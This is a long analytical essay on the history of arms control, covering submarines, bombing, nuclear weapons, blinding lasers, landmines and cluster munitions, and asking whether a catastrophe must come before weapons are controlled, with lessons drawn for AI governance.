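Submarines belong in the upper right of the table, among the weapons that caused a catastrophe and did not come under lasting control. Including passengers and the dead of other countries, their toll in 1914–18 probably just reaches the threshold of tens of thousands, and their toll in World War II easily passed it. They are therefore good evidence against the version of the claim in which a catastrophe is sufficient for control. Bombing is a harder case. It killed far too few people in World War I to count as a catastrophe, so the failures to control it in 1923 and 1934 prove little. It certainly caused a catastrophe in World War II, and general rules followed 32 years after the war ended, but states obey them too unevenly to call the weapon controlled.

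The rules on submarines and bombing were vague and unworkable largely because both weapons were so valuable militarily. Governments knew that people were horrified by them, and clear rules that any navy or air force could have followed were available. Britain proposed abolishing submarines, Hoover proposed abolishing bombers, and states could have agreed to use submarines only against warships. Each time, some governments refused because they valued the weapon too much. Diplomats then wrote rules that let states keep the weapon but forbade the most effective way of using it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost the protection of being underwater, and a bomber that aimed only at factories could not reliably hit them.

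Such rules were also hard to keep by mutual restraint. Scharre and Lamberth borrow the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies who cannot talk to each other can still observe a limit if it is simple and obvious. "No gas" was such a limit, but "only military targets" was a matter of degree, and each side could mistake the other's errors for deliberate attacks. Leaders could also keep gas locked in depots until they decided to use it, while bomber crews were already carrying bombs and could get lost at night.

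In Britain, fear of bombing helped to create the bomber force. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force in the 1920s, had seen how badly a few German raids frightened Londoners. He claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, and his air force prepared to frighten Germans the same way, with bombing on a much larger scale.

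## Nuclear weapons

American bombers destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. The two atomic bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year, most of them civilians. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and agreed no limit on their arsenals until 1972, although the prospects for control had looked unusually good at first, when only one country had the weapon and everyone knew what it had done. They accepted some other limits before 1972, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. States may have learned this restraint from the bombings, from later near misses, or from fear of a war that never happened.

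### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

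The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work and decided unanimously that it could not work alone. A country that makes fuel for power stations takes nearly all the steps needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would be looking for a difference in intention. Watching a single uranium plant of one common type would take about 300 people. The inspectors' work would be dreary, and they would know less about new methods than the engineers they were watching. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

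But the consultants saw one big advantage. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled the world's uranium could control the bomb. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry and take them over in stages:

1. The United States would tell other governments enough of the theory for them to judge the plan.
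2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
3. It would take over the plants that made bomb material and build others elsewhere, so that no country had most of them.
4. It would take over research on atomic explosives, and the United States would give up its bombs.

Under this plan, inspectors would no longer have to guess what a plant was for, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation. If a government seized a plant on its own territory, other countries would have plants too and would have time to respond.

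The consultants did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require a halt at the outset or on any particular date. To reassure Washington, the consultants also pointed out that the Americans would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway, but this was bound to worry Moscow.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the proposal. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded that violators always be punished and that no great power be able to block the punishment with its veto in the UN Security Council. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch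 Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he told the delegates that "the terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them". Ten months after Hiroshima, he in effect rejected the sufficient version of the catastrophe-first claim.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all they had within three months. They would have six months from the start of the agreement to pass laws punishing violators, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report in the National Library of New Zealand. International control would come later, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it alone would have had to disarm.

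Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered least. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. He had a better criticism of the plan's stages, arguing that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the Americans gave up anything comparable.

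The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote came nearly seventeen months after Hiroshima, but the United States and the Soviet Union had been deadlocked since June. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

### Why Hiroshima was not enough

Joseph Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, the month of the bombings. Soviet documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he and his foreign minister followed the UN talks closely, but not that they wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately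 told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

American leaders were not desperate for an agreement either. They were bringing their soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted because "we've got it and they haven't". Many also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets would need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb, but they tested one in August 1949.

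Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. The hardest to remove was the conflict between inspection and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet targets to them. They doubt that better diplomacy would have helped, and suggest that a bargain would have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong.

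Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the bombings and the war made radical proposals respectable, and the United States officially offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body, which no great power had done before. This openness did not last long. A week after Baruch's speech, and ten months after "the first shock of horror", The Spectator (1946) was already discussing how to keep the public's attention on the subject.

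Horror of nuclear weapons also led some people to favour war or the threat of it. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a famous pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war, because he thought a later war between two nuclear powers would be far worse. Hiroshima convinced nearly everyone that atomic weapons mattered enormously, but that gave states as much reason to acquire them as to ban them.

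### The build-up

The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, could be a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Kissinger and Allison, in their 2023 article on AI arms control, wrote that the two superpowers together had more than 60,000 weapons at the peak. The American arsenal peaked in the late 1960s, at over 31,000, and the Soviet one in the mid-1980s, at over 40,000.

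By 1962, American intelligence estimated that even if the United States struck first and the attack went well, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. Estimates like this frightened both governments, but both kept building weapons because each wanted enough to destroy the other even after being struck first. Each also treated the other's new missiles as a reason to build more.

### Fallout and the test moratorium

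The first nuclear restraint that both superpowers observed applied to tests. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

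Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing within weeks. In Japan, more than 30 million people had signed petitions against nuclear weapons by the summer of 1955. Later in the decade, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth. Parents in countries that had never suffered a nuclear attack now saw a danger to their own children.

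The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a large series of them. The United States and Britain finished their own series and agreed to stop when talks on a permanent ban opened that October. From November 1958, none of the three tested a nuclear weapon for nearly three years, though they had no treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the next month exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

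The moratorium was therefore a weak limit, but it matters for the catastrophe-first claim because it came four years before the Cuban missile crisis. Its main cause was harm from testing, which had visibly killed very few people. If Bravo counts as a warning shot, it was an effective one, perhaps because the moratorium required so little of either side. Both had just completed a round of tests, and each could start again if the other did.

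### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remove the missiles. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison reports that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

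The worst day was 27 October. A Soviet crew shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. In the Atlantic, US destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The American crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo until another officer talked him out of it. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

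Two agreements followed within a year. In June 1963 the two sides agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and both leaders had resorted to radio broadcasts to save time. The hotline is the clearest case of learning from the crisis, since it fixed something that had visibly gone wrong. Neither side had to give up any military strength for it.

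The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators in Moscow finished it in less than two weeks, but they already had most of it when they started. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain had proposed a draft very similar to the final treaty. The Soviet Union rejected that draft.

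The crisis probably helped change Khrushchev's mind and made it easier for Kennedy to win over the US Senate. Khrushchev had other motives, including a worsening quarrel with China, which opposed the treaty and was close to testing its own bomb. The near miss explains the treaty's timing better than its content, which came from eight years of worry about fallout.

The treaty also permitted underground tests, because the negotiators could not agree on inspections to detect them. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Children's milk became safer, but the two superpowers conducted more tests after 1963 than before, and weapons development continued much as before.

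Not everyone learned restraint from the Cuban missile crisis. A senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union then built up its long-range missiles until it caught up with the United States around the end of the 1960s.

Governments learned even less from other near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The public did not hear of it until the 1990s. Leaders can learn from a near miss only if they know about it and recognise how close it was. The Cuban crisis was unusual because both leaders had lived through it and had to explain it to their countries.

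### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Allison says Kennedy feared that such a world would bring one Cuban missile crisis after another, and credits this fear for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which states signed in 1968. But Ireland had proposed limiting the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly had unanimously endorsed the idea in December 1961, before the crisis.

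Under the NPT, the five countries that had tested a bomb by the end of 1966 may keep their weapons, but they must not help others to get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they receive help with peaceful nuclear energy. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own weapons. North Korea joined but violated the treaty and later left. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

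The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is good evidence that governments can act on a danger before it arrives, since no small nuclear power had launched a nuclear attack when they agreed to it. They did, however, know from Hiroshima what such an attack would look like. The treaty was also easy for the strongest countries to support because it mostly limited everyone else. Trager (2022) observes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful.

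The superpowers also agreed to a 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit and a 1971 treaty that banned them on the seabed. Nobody had put any in either place, and neither side saw much military value in doing so.

### The missile treaties

By about 1970 each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Missile defences could make this situation less stable. A country with good defences might hope to attack first and then shoot down whatever missiles the enemy had left. Its rival, expecting this, would build more missiles and might feel pressed to fire them early in a crisis.

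The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, later reduced to one. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Neither side admitted inspectors, but each could count the other's missile silos and radars by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The companion agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile, and the arsenals kept growing.

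The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was much stricter. The two countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total, and let inspectors watch. President Ronald Reagan had been shaken in 1983 by a television film about nuclear war and by reports that Soviet leaders had feared a real attack during a NATO exercise. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called the Chernobyl accident of 1986 another grim warning about the nuclear age. He also wanted to spend less on weapons and more on a failing economy, and he was willing to accept the inspections that his predecessors had refused since 1946. Treaties in 1991 and 2010 cut long-range weapons.

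No single event can explain all these agreements. The 1972 treaties came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, but just after the US and Soviet arsenals had become roughly equal. Zaidi and Dafoe found that this condition was missing in 1946.

### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

Deterrence is the simplest explanation for why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. No leader would start a nuclear war that would destroy his own country. This fits the Soviet–American rivalry well, but it cannot explain restraint against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. The United States did not use nuclear weapons again in the four years after Nagasaki, when it alone had them, or later against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991.

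Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed that made using nuclear weapons almost unthinkable. The documents partly support this. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, so they clearly felt constrained by it. Leaders may thus have learned from Hiroshima not to use the bomb, even if it did little to stop them building it.

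Skeptics reply that American leaders had practical reasons for restraint. In Korea and Vietnam they saw few good targets, worried about the Soviet response and did not want to set a precedent. The public's aversion to using nuclear weapons also looks weak. In a 2017 study of a hypothetical war with Iran by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, more than half of the Americans surveyed preferred a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians to an invasion in which 20,000 Americans would die. Presidents may feel more bound by the taboo than voters do.

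The third explanation is luck. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 percent every year, the world would have had about a 44 percent chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without it. At 2 percent a year, the chance would be about 19 percent, and at 5 percent a year, it would be less than 2 percent. So the record makes a very high average risk unlikely, but it is consistent with both a safe system and a moderately dangerous one that got lucky.

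Allison attributes the absence of nuclear war to both luck and wise statecraft. He cites a CIA estimate that put the odds of a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine at 50–50 if Russian lines collapsed and Ukraine threatened Crimea. Deterrence probably explains most of the restraint between nuclear powers, while the taboo against using nuclear weapons seems to do more to protect countries without them. The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that luck also mattered.

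### Kissinger and Allison's reading

Kissinger and Allison think this history is the best available guide for AI, as long as nobody treats it as a recipe. They mainly argue that deadly rivals found shared interests without fighting each other. Neither superpower needed a catastrophe to see that both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, terrorists and their own disobedient officers. The Americans developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from arming a weapon without a code, and they had good reason to want the Soviets to have such locks too.

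They also propose a much less hopeful rule, that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They conclude that proposals to pause or abolish AI, or to put it under a world authority, repeat the nuclear proposals that failed. The failure of the Baruch plan supports this conclusion. The treaty on missile defences is a partial exception to the rule, since both countries gave up most of a technology that might have saved them, but only after developing it and finding that it would not work well enough.

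Kissinger and Allison then give three differences between nuclear weapons and AI:

- Governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and compete fiercely with one another.
- Nuclear weapons are physical objects that states can count. AI is digital, and outsiders can hardly observe its development or deployment.
- Nuclear arms control took decades. AI is advancing too fast for long negotiations, and they want limits in place before states build it into their security systems.

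The second difference looks the most serious. Nearly every nuclear limit that worked covered something the other side could detect, such as an explosion in the atmosphere, a silo or a missile. In 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. The record on speed is less discouraging than Kissinger and Allison suggest, because governments moved quickly in 1963 once they had the will and a draft diplomats had already prepared.

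Their article called for an early meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, and the two governments have since agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Allison sounded gloomier in 2024, when he wrote that, "absent a major catastrophic failure", Washington was unlikely to limit AI any better in the coming decade than it had limited social media. He came close to claiming that a catastrophe is necessary before controls are adopted, at least for American domestic rules.

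### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would keep to these limits as long as the United States did. The treaty's procedures for verifying this are no longer in use. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

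The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, less than a fifth of the peak number. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count 9,745 of them in military stockpiles, about 130 more than a year earlier. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and their institute, SIPRI, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its own.

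The NPT is under strain too. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, as Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens* reports. Continuous IAEA monitoring in Iran ended after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Governments have abandoned three nuclear arms treaties since 2000 because their rivals had changed, not because people had forgotten Hiroshima and Cuba. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 because it was worried about missiles from smaller countries such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and because the treaty did not bind China. New START lapsed amid the war in Ukraine and American demands that China join any new limits. Japan had abandoned the warship treaties in the 1930s for a similar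 reason.

The limits that never depended on an equal balance between two countries have lasted best. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since China did in 1980, even though China never signed the 1963 treaty banning such tests. Nuclear powers have also lost several wars without using their nuclear weapons. If limits weakened mainly because memories fade, we would expect these to weaken first, since they owe the most to public horror.

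In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) studied 128 arms control agreements and found 17 with independent verification from the 1990s but none from the following decade. They argue that such agreements require mutual trust at a moment when both sides are highly vulnerable. The United States and Russia can still destroy each other within an hour, so vulnerability alone is evidently not enough to keep a treaty in force.

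## Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Gas, submarines, bombers and the atomic bomb did most of their harm in the two world wars, but states have also made rules for weapons that no great war had made notorious. They renounced explosive bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, when hardly anyone had used either in battle. Many states gave up landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after these weapons had killed and injured civilians a few at a time for decades.

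### Explosive and expanding bullets

In the 1860s the Russian army had a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, intended for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 a newer version also exploded in soft targets, including people. Russia offered to give it up if other states did the same, and in 1868 nineteen states met in St Petersburg and renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves. Explosive bullets had done very little harm, but Russia may have had in mind the Crimean War, in which it suffered about 256,000 casualties. It may also have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting the bullet.

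The preamble has had more influence than the ban. Its reasoning, reprinted in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), is that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough for this, and that a weapon goes too far if it uselessly increases the suffering of men already disabled. Lawyers call this the rule against unnecessary suffering, and campaigners against later weapons have relied on it ever since.

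In the 1890s, Britain's new rifle fired a small, fast bullet that often failed to stop a charging man, so the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making one that spread out on impact. The government argued that the rule allowed this because the bullet expanded rather than exploded. At The Hague in 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, opposed a ban on expanding bullets, claiming that a "savage" would keep advancing after two or three ordinary bullets had gone through him. The chairman replied that the proposed ban closely followed the wording Britain had approved in 1868. Other delegations supported the ban partly because they expected it to hurt only Britain. Britain joined the ban in 1907, mainly because refusing was damaging its reputation.

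Armies have mostly kept the rule on expanding bullets, although many police forces use them. They have kept the rule on explosive bullets less well. Pilots partly disregarded it in World War I, and German and Soviet snipers fired explosive bullets at each other in World War II. Armies gave up little under either rule, since an ordinary bullet will usually put a soldier out of action.

### The campaign against blinding lasers

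Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs. The beam can also burn the retina in a fraction of a second. From the mid-1970s, American companies developed lasers to disable enemy sights and sensors. These lasers could also blind soldiers looking through the equipment. Peters writes that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons by 1995 without fully fielding any of them.

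In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who worked on the campaign, describes what happened in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. A few states interested in the weapons opposed the resolution, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the subject at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, but met the same indifference.

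The ICRC then collected evidence at four meetings between 1989 and 1991, where experts discussed lasers, eye injuries, the psychology of blindness and the law. At one meeting, they compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing him. Peters answers that most weapons do not kill most of the people they hit. Rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties, and about half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Blinded soldiers never return to duty, and no treatment can repair their eyes.

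The 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) lets its members add protocols on particular weapons, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention, mainly because its rules on landmines were so weak. This gave the campaign an opportunity, and Sweden pressed the other members until they left open the possibility of a protocol on another weapon.

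In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918…Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in World War I. Cornelio Sommaruga, the ICRC's president, said blinding weapons "should be banned before the disaster begins," according to Inter Press Service. Twenty-five countries had spoken in favour of a protocol by January 1995, and only the United States had openly opposed one.

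That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a portable "laser disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. In its sales leaflet, the company said the device could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy soldier. The US Army was planning to buy about 2,500 rifle-mounted lasers that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer assume such weapons were decades away.

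The Pentagon changed its position within a few months. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, asking for a ban. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for its first rifle lasers. The next day Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support a treaty. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser programme on 5 October, while the review conference was meeting in Vienna. On 13 October the conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons.

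### What the laser protocol covers

Parties to the protocol may not use or transfer lasers designed to blind the naked eye permanently. Its other provisions are weaker than Sweden wanted. British and American delegates worried that a soldier could be charged with a war crime if his range-finder accidentally blinded someone. The protocol therefore requires states only to take "all feasible precautions" with other lasers, and it exempts blindness that is a side effect of using them, even against optical equipment. This is a serious loophole, because a laser aimed at a pair of binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars.

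Ten states also wanted to prohibit production. Four states refused because a production ban would need inspections, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The protocol has no verification provisions.

A few weeks later, in November 1995, W. Hays Parks, the American military lawyer who doubted Britain's sincerity about submarine rules, wrote in an army memorandum that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996. The protocol needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, and according to the Acronym Institute's list, none of the first twenty states to ratify was a permanent member of the UN Security Council. All five joined later, the United States last, in 2009.

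The protocol has worked despite its gaps. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser from sale, and no state is known to have used a blinding laser in war since 1995. Inter Press Service mentioned unconfirmed reports of earlier use in the Iran–Iraq War and the former Yugoslavia. Chinese ships have pointed lasers at Australian and Philippine crews in recent years, but nobody has shown that the lasers were designed to blind permanently.

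Doswald-Beck called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet used in battle. That leaves out the 1899 declaration on gas shells, which the great powers broke in the next major war. The laser ban has lasted three decades, but great powers have not fought each other in that time.

### Crootof's objection

In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the laser protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the two weapons have very little in common. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, combined her own study of past bans with that of Watts to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. A ban is easier, for example, if:

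- the weapon is ineffective, or armies have another way to do the same job;
- armed forces have not yet built it into their units and plans;
- its effects are well understood;
- the ban is clear and narrow;
- other states can identify violations.

Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could still use lasers to aim, to dazzle people temporarily or to kill them. Crootof calls it "morally bizarre" that the law allows a laser that kills but not one that blinds. In her view, autonomous weapons clearly met only one of the twelve conditions, an active public campaign.

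Human Rights Watch had already acknowledged that autonomous weapons could transform war in a way that blinding lasers would not, and argued that this made an early ban more urgent. Crootof answers that the same difference makes states less willing to accept a ban. Her argument is stronger, because the urgency of a ban does not make armies more willing to give up the weapon.

Peters explains that blinding lasers had little military value because the operator needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and hits are hard to confirm. When Perry consulted his senior officers, few defended blinding as a method of war. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that many people were uncomfortable with the idea and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

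Yet these lasers' low value was much less obvious before the campaign. American military studies in the early 1980s had called them "highly effective force multipliers", and the army was still buying them the day before Perry's announcement. The campaign forced the Pentagon to explain what the weapon was for, which it could not do convincingly. The ICRC also warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so other armies and armed groups would soon have them too. This was a strong argument in Washington because American forces depended heavily on binoculars, sights and other optics. The Marine Corps had already warned that enemy lasers could stop its men from looking towards the front.

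The laser protocol belongs in the lower left of the table, among weapons that states controlled without a catastrophe. It disproves the "necessary" version of the claim as stated. A defender could still argue that catastrophe has to come first for weapons that armies badly want. The laser ban is no evidence against that narrower claim, which is also much closer to what people fear about AI.

### Landmines and the Ottawa treaty

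An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or catches its tripwire, and it can remain dangerous for decades after a war. Armies and rebels laid millions of mines in Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique. In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians.

The CCW already had a protocol on mines, but it did not apply to civil wars, where much of this harm occurred. Talks to strengthen it broke down in Vienna in October 1995, at the same conference that adopted the laser protocol, and negotiators did not agree on a revised text until May 1996. The new rules, which Goldblat describes in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, covered civil wars, prohibited antipersonnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find, and encouraged armies to use mines that destroy themselves. But states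 could go on using undetectable mines for years, and Goldblat concluded that the changes could not reduce casualties significantly. More than thirty governments, including the American one, already said they wanted a total ban.

The consensus rule had helped the laser protocol, because nobody wanted to block it once Perry changed his mind. In the landmine negotiations, the same rule let countries such as Russia, China, India and Pakistan keep the restrictions as weak as they liked.

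In October 1996 Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Unlike the CCW talks, these had a deadline, limited full membership to states that supported a ban, let two-thirds of those states adopt the text by a vote, and had campaigners in the room. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that six organisations had started in 1992, brought mine survivors to meet the delegates and told the press which governments were making difficulties.

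Public attention grew quickly, especially after Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997. Fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the Gulf War, also helped the campaign by publicly telling President Bill Clinton in 1996 that the United States could do without antipersonnel mines. Clinton's government nevertheless asked for an exception for Korea and the right to delay some of the treaty's rules. The other negotiators refused, and the United States did not join.

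In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa treaty. It prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, but mines meant for vehicles remain legal. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they commit to helping survivors.

*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 comment in the Yale Law Journal, treats the weaker 1996 protocol as the better model for new weapons. One strong piece of evidence for this view is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined the protocol, while none of them joined the Ottawa treaty. But they agreed to the protocol because it required much less.

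### Cluster munitions and the Oslo process

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Many of these fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. American aircraft dropped about 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and people there still die from them. In the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel fired perhaps four million bomblets, most in the last three days.

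In November 2006 the members of the CCW could agree only to keep talking about cluster munitions. Norway immediately announced that it would start separate negotiations, and in Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. They finished it in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it that December. Uppsala University (2026) summarises the method as a goal, a deadline, voting and a place for civil society. To accommodate some military needs, the treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet can find a single target and destroy or disable itself when it fails.

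Holding separate talks had a drawback. In 2011 the United States tried to get a weaker rule through the CCW that would have banned older cluster munitions and allowed newer ones. Some of the big producers might have accepted it. About fifty states, most of them committed to the stronger treaty, opposed it because they thought it would make the remaining weapons respectable, and the proposal failed.

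| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Revised mine protocol, 1996 | Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Cluster treaty, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How states decided | Consensus | Consensus | Two-thirds vote possible | Two-thirds vote possible |
| Total ban on possession | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | All joined | None joined | None joined |

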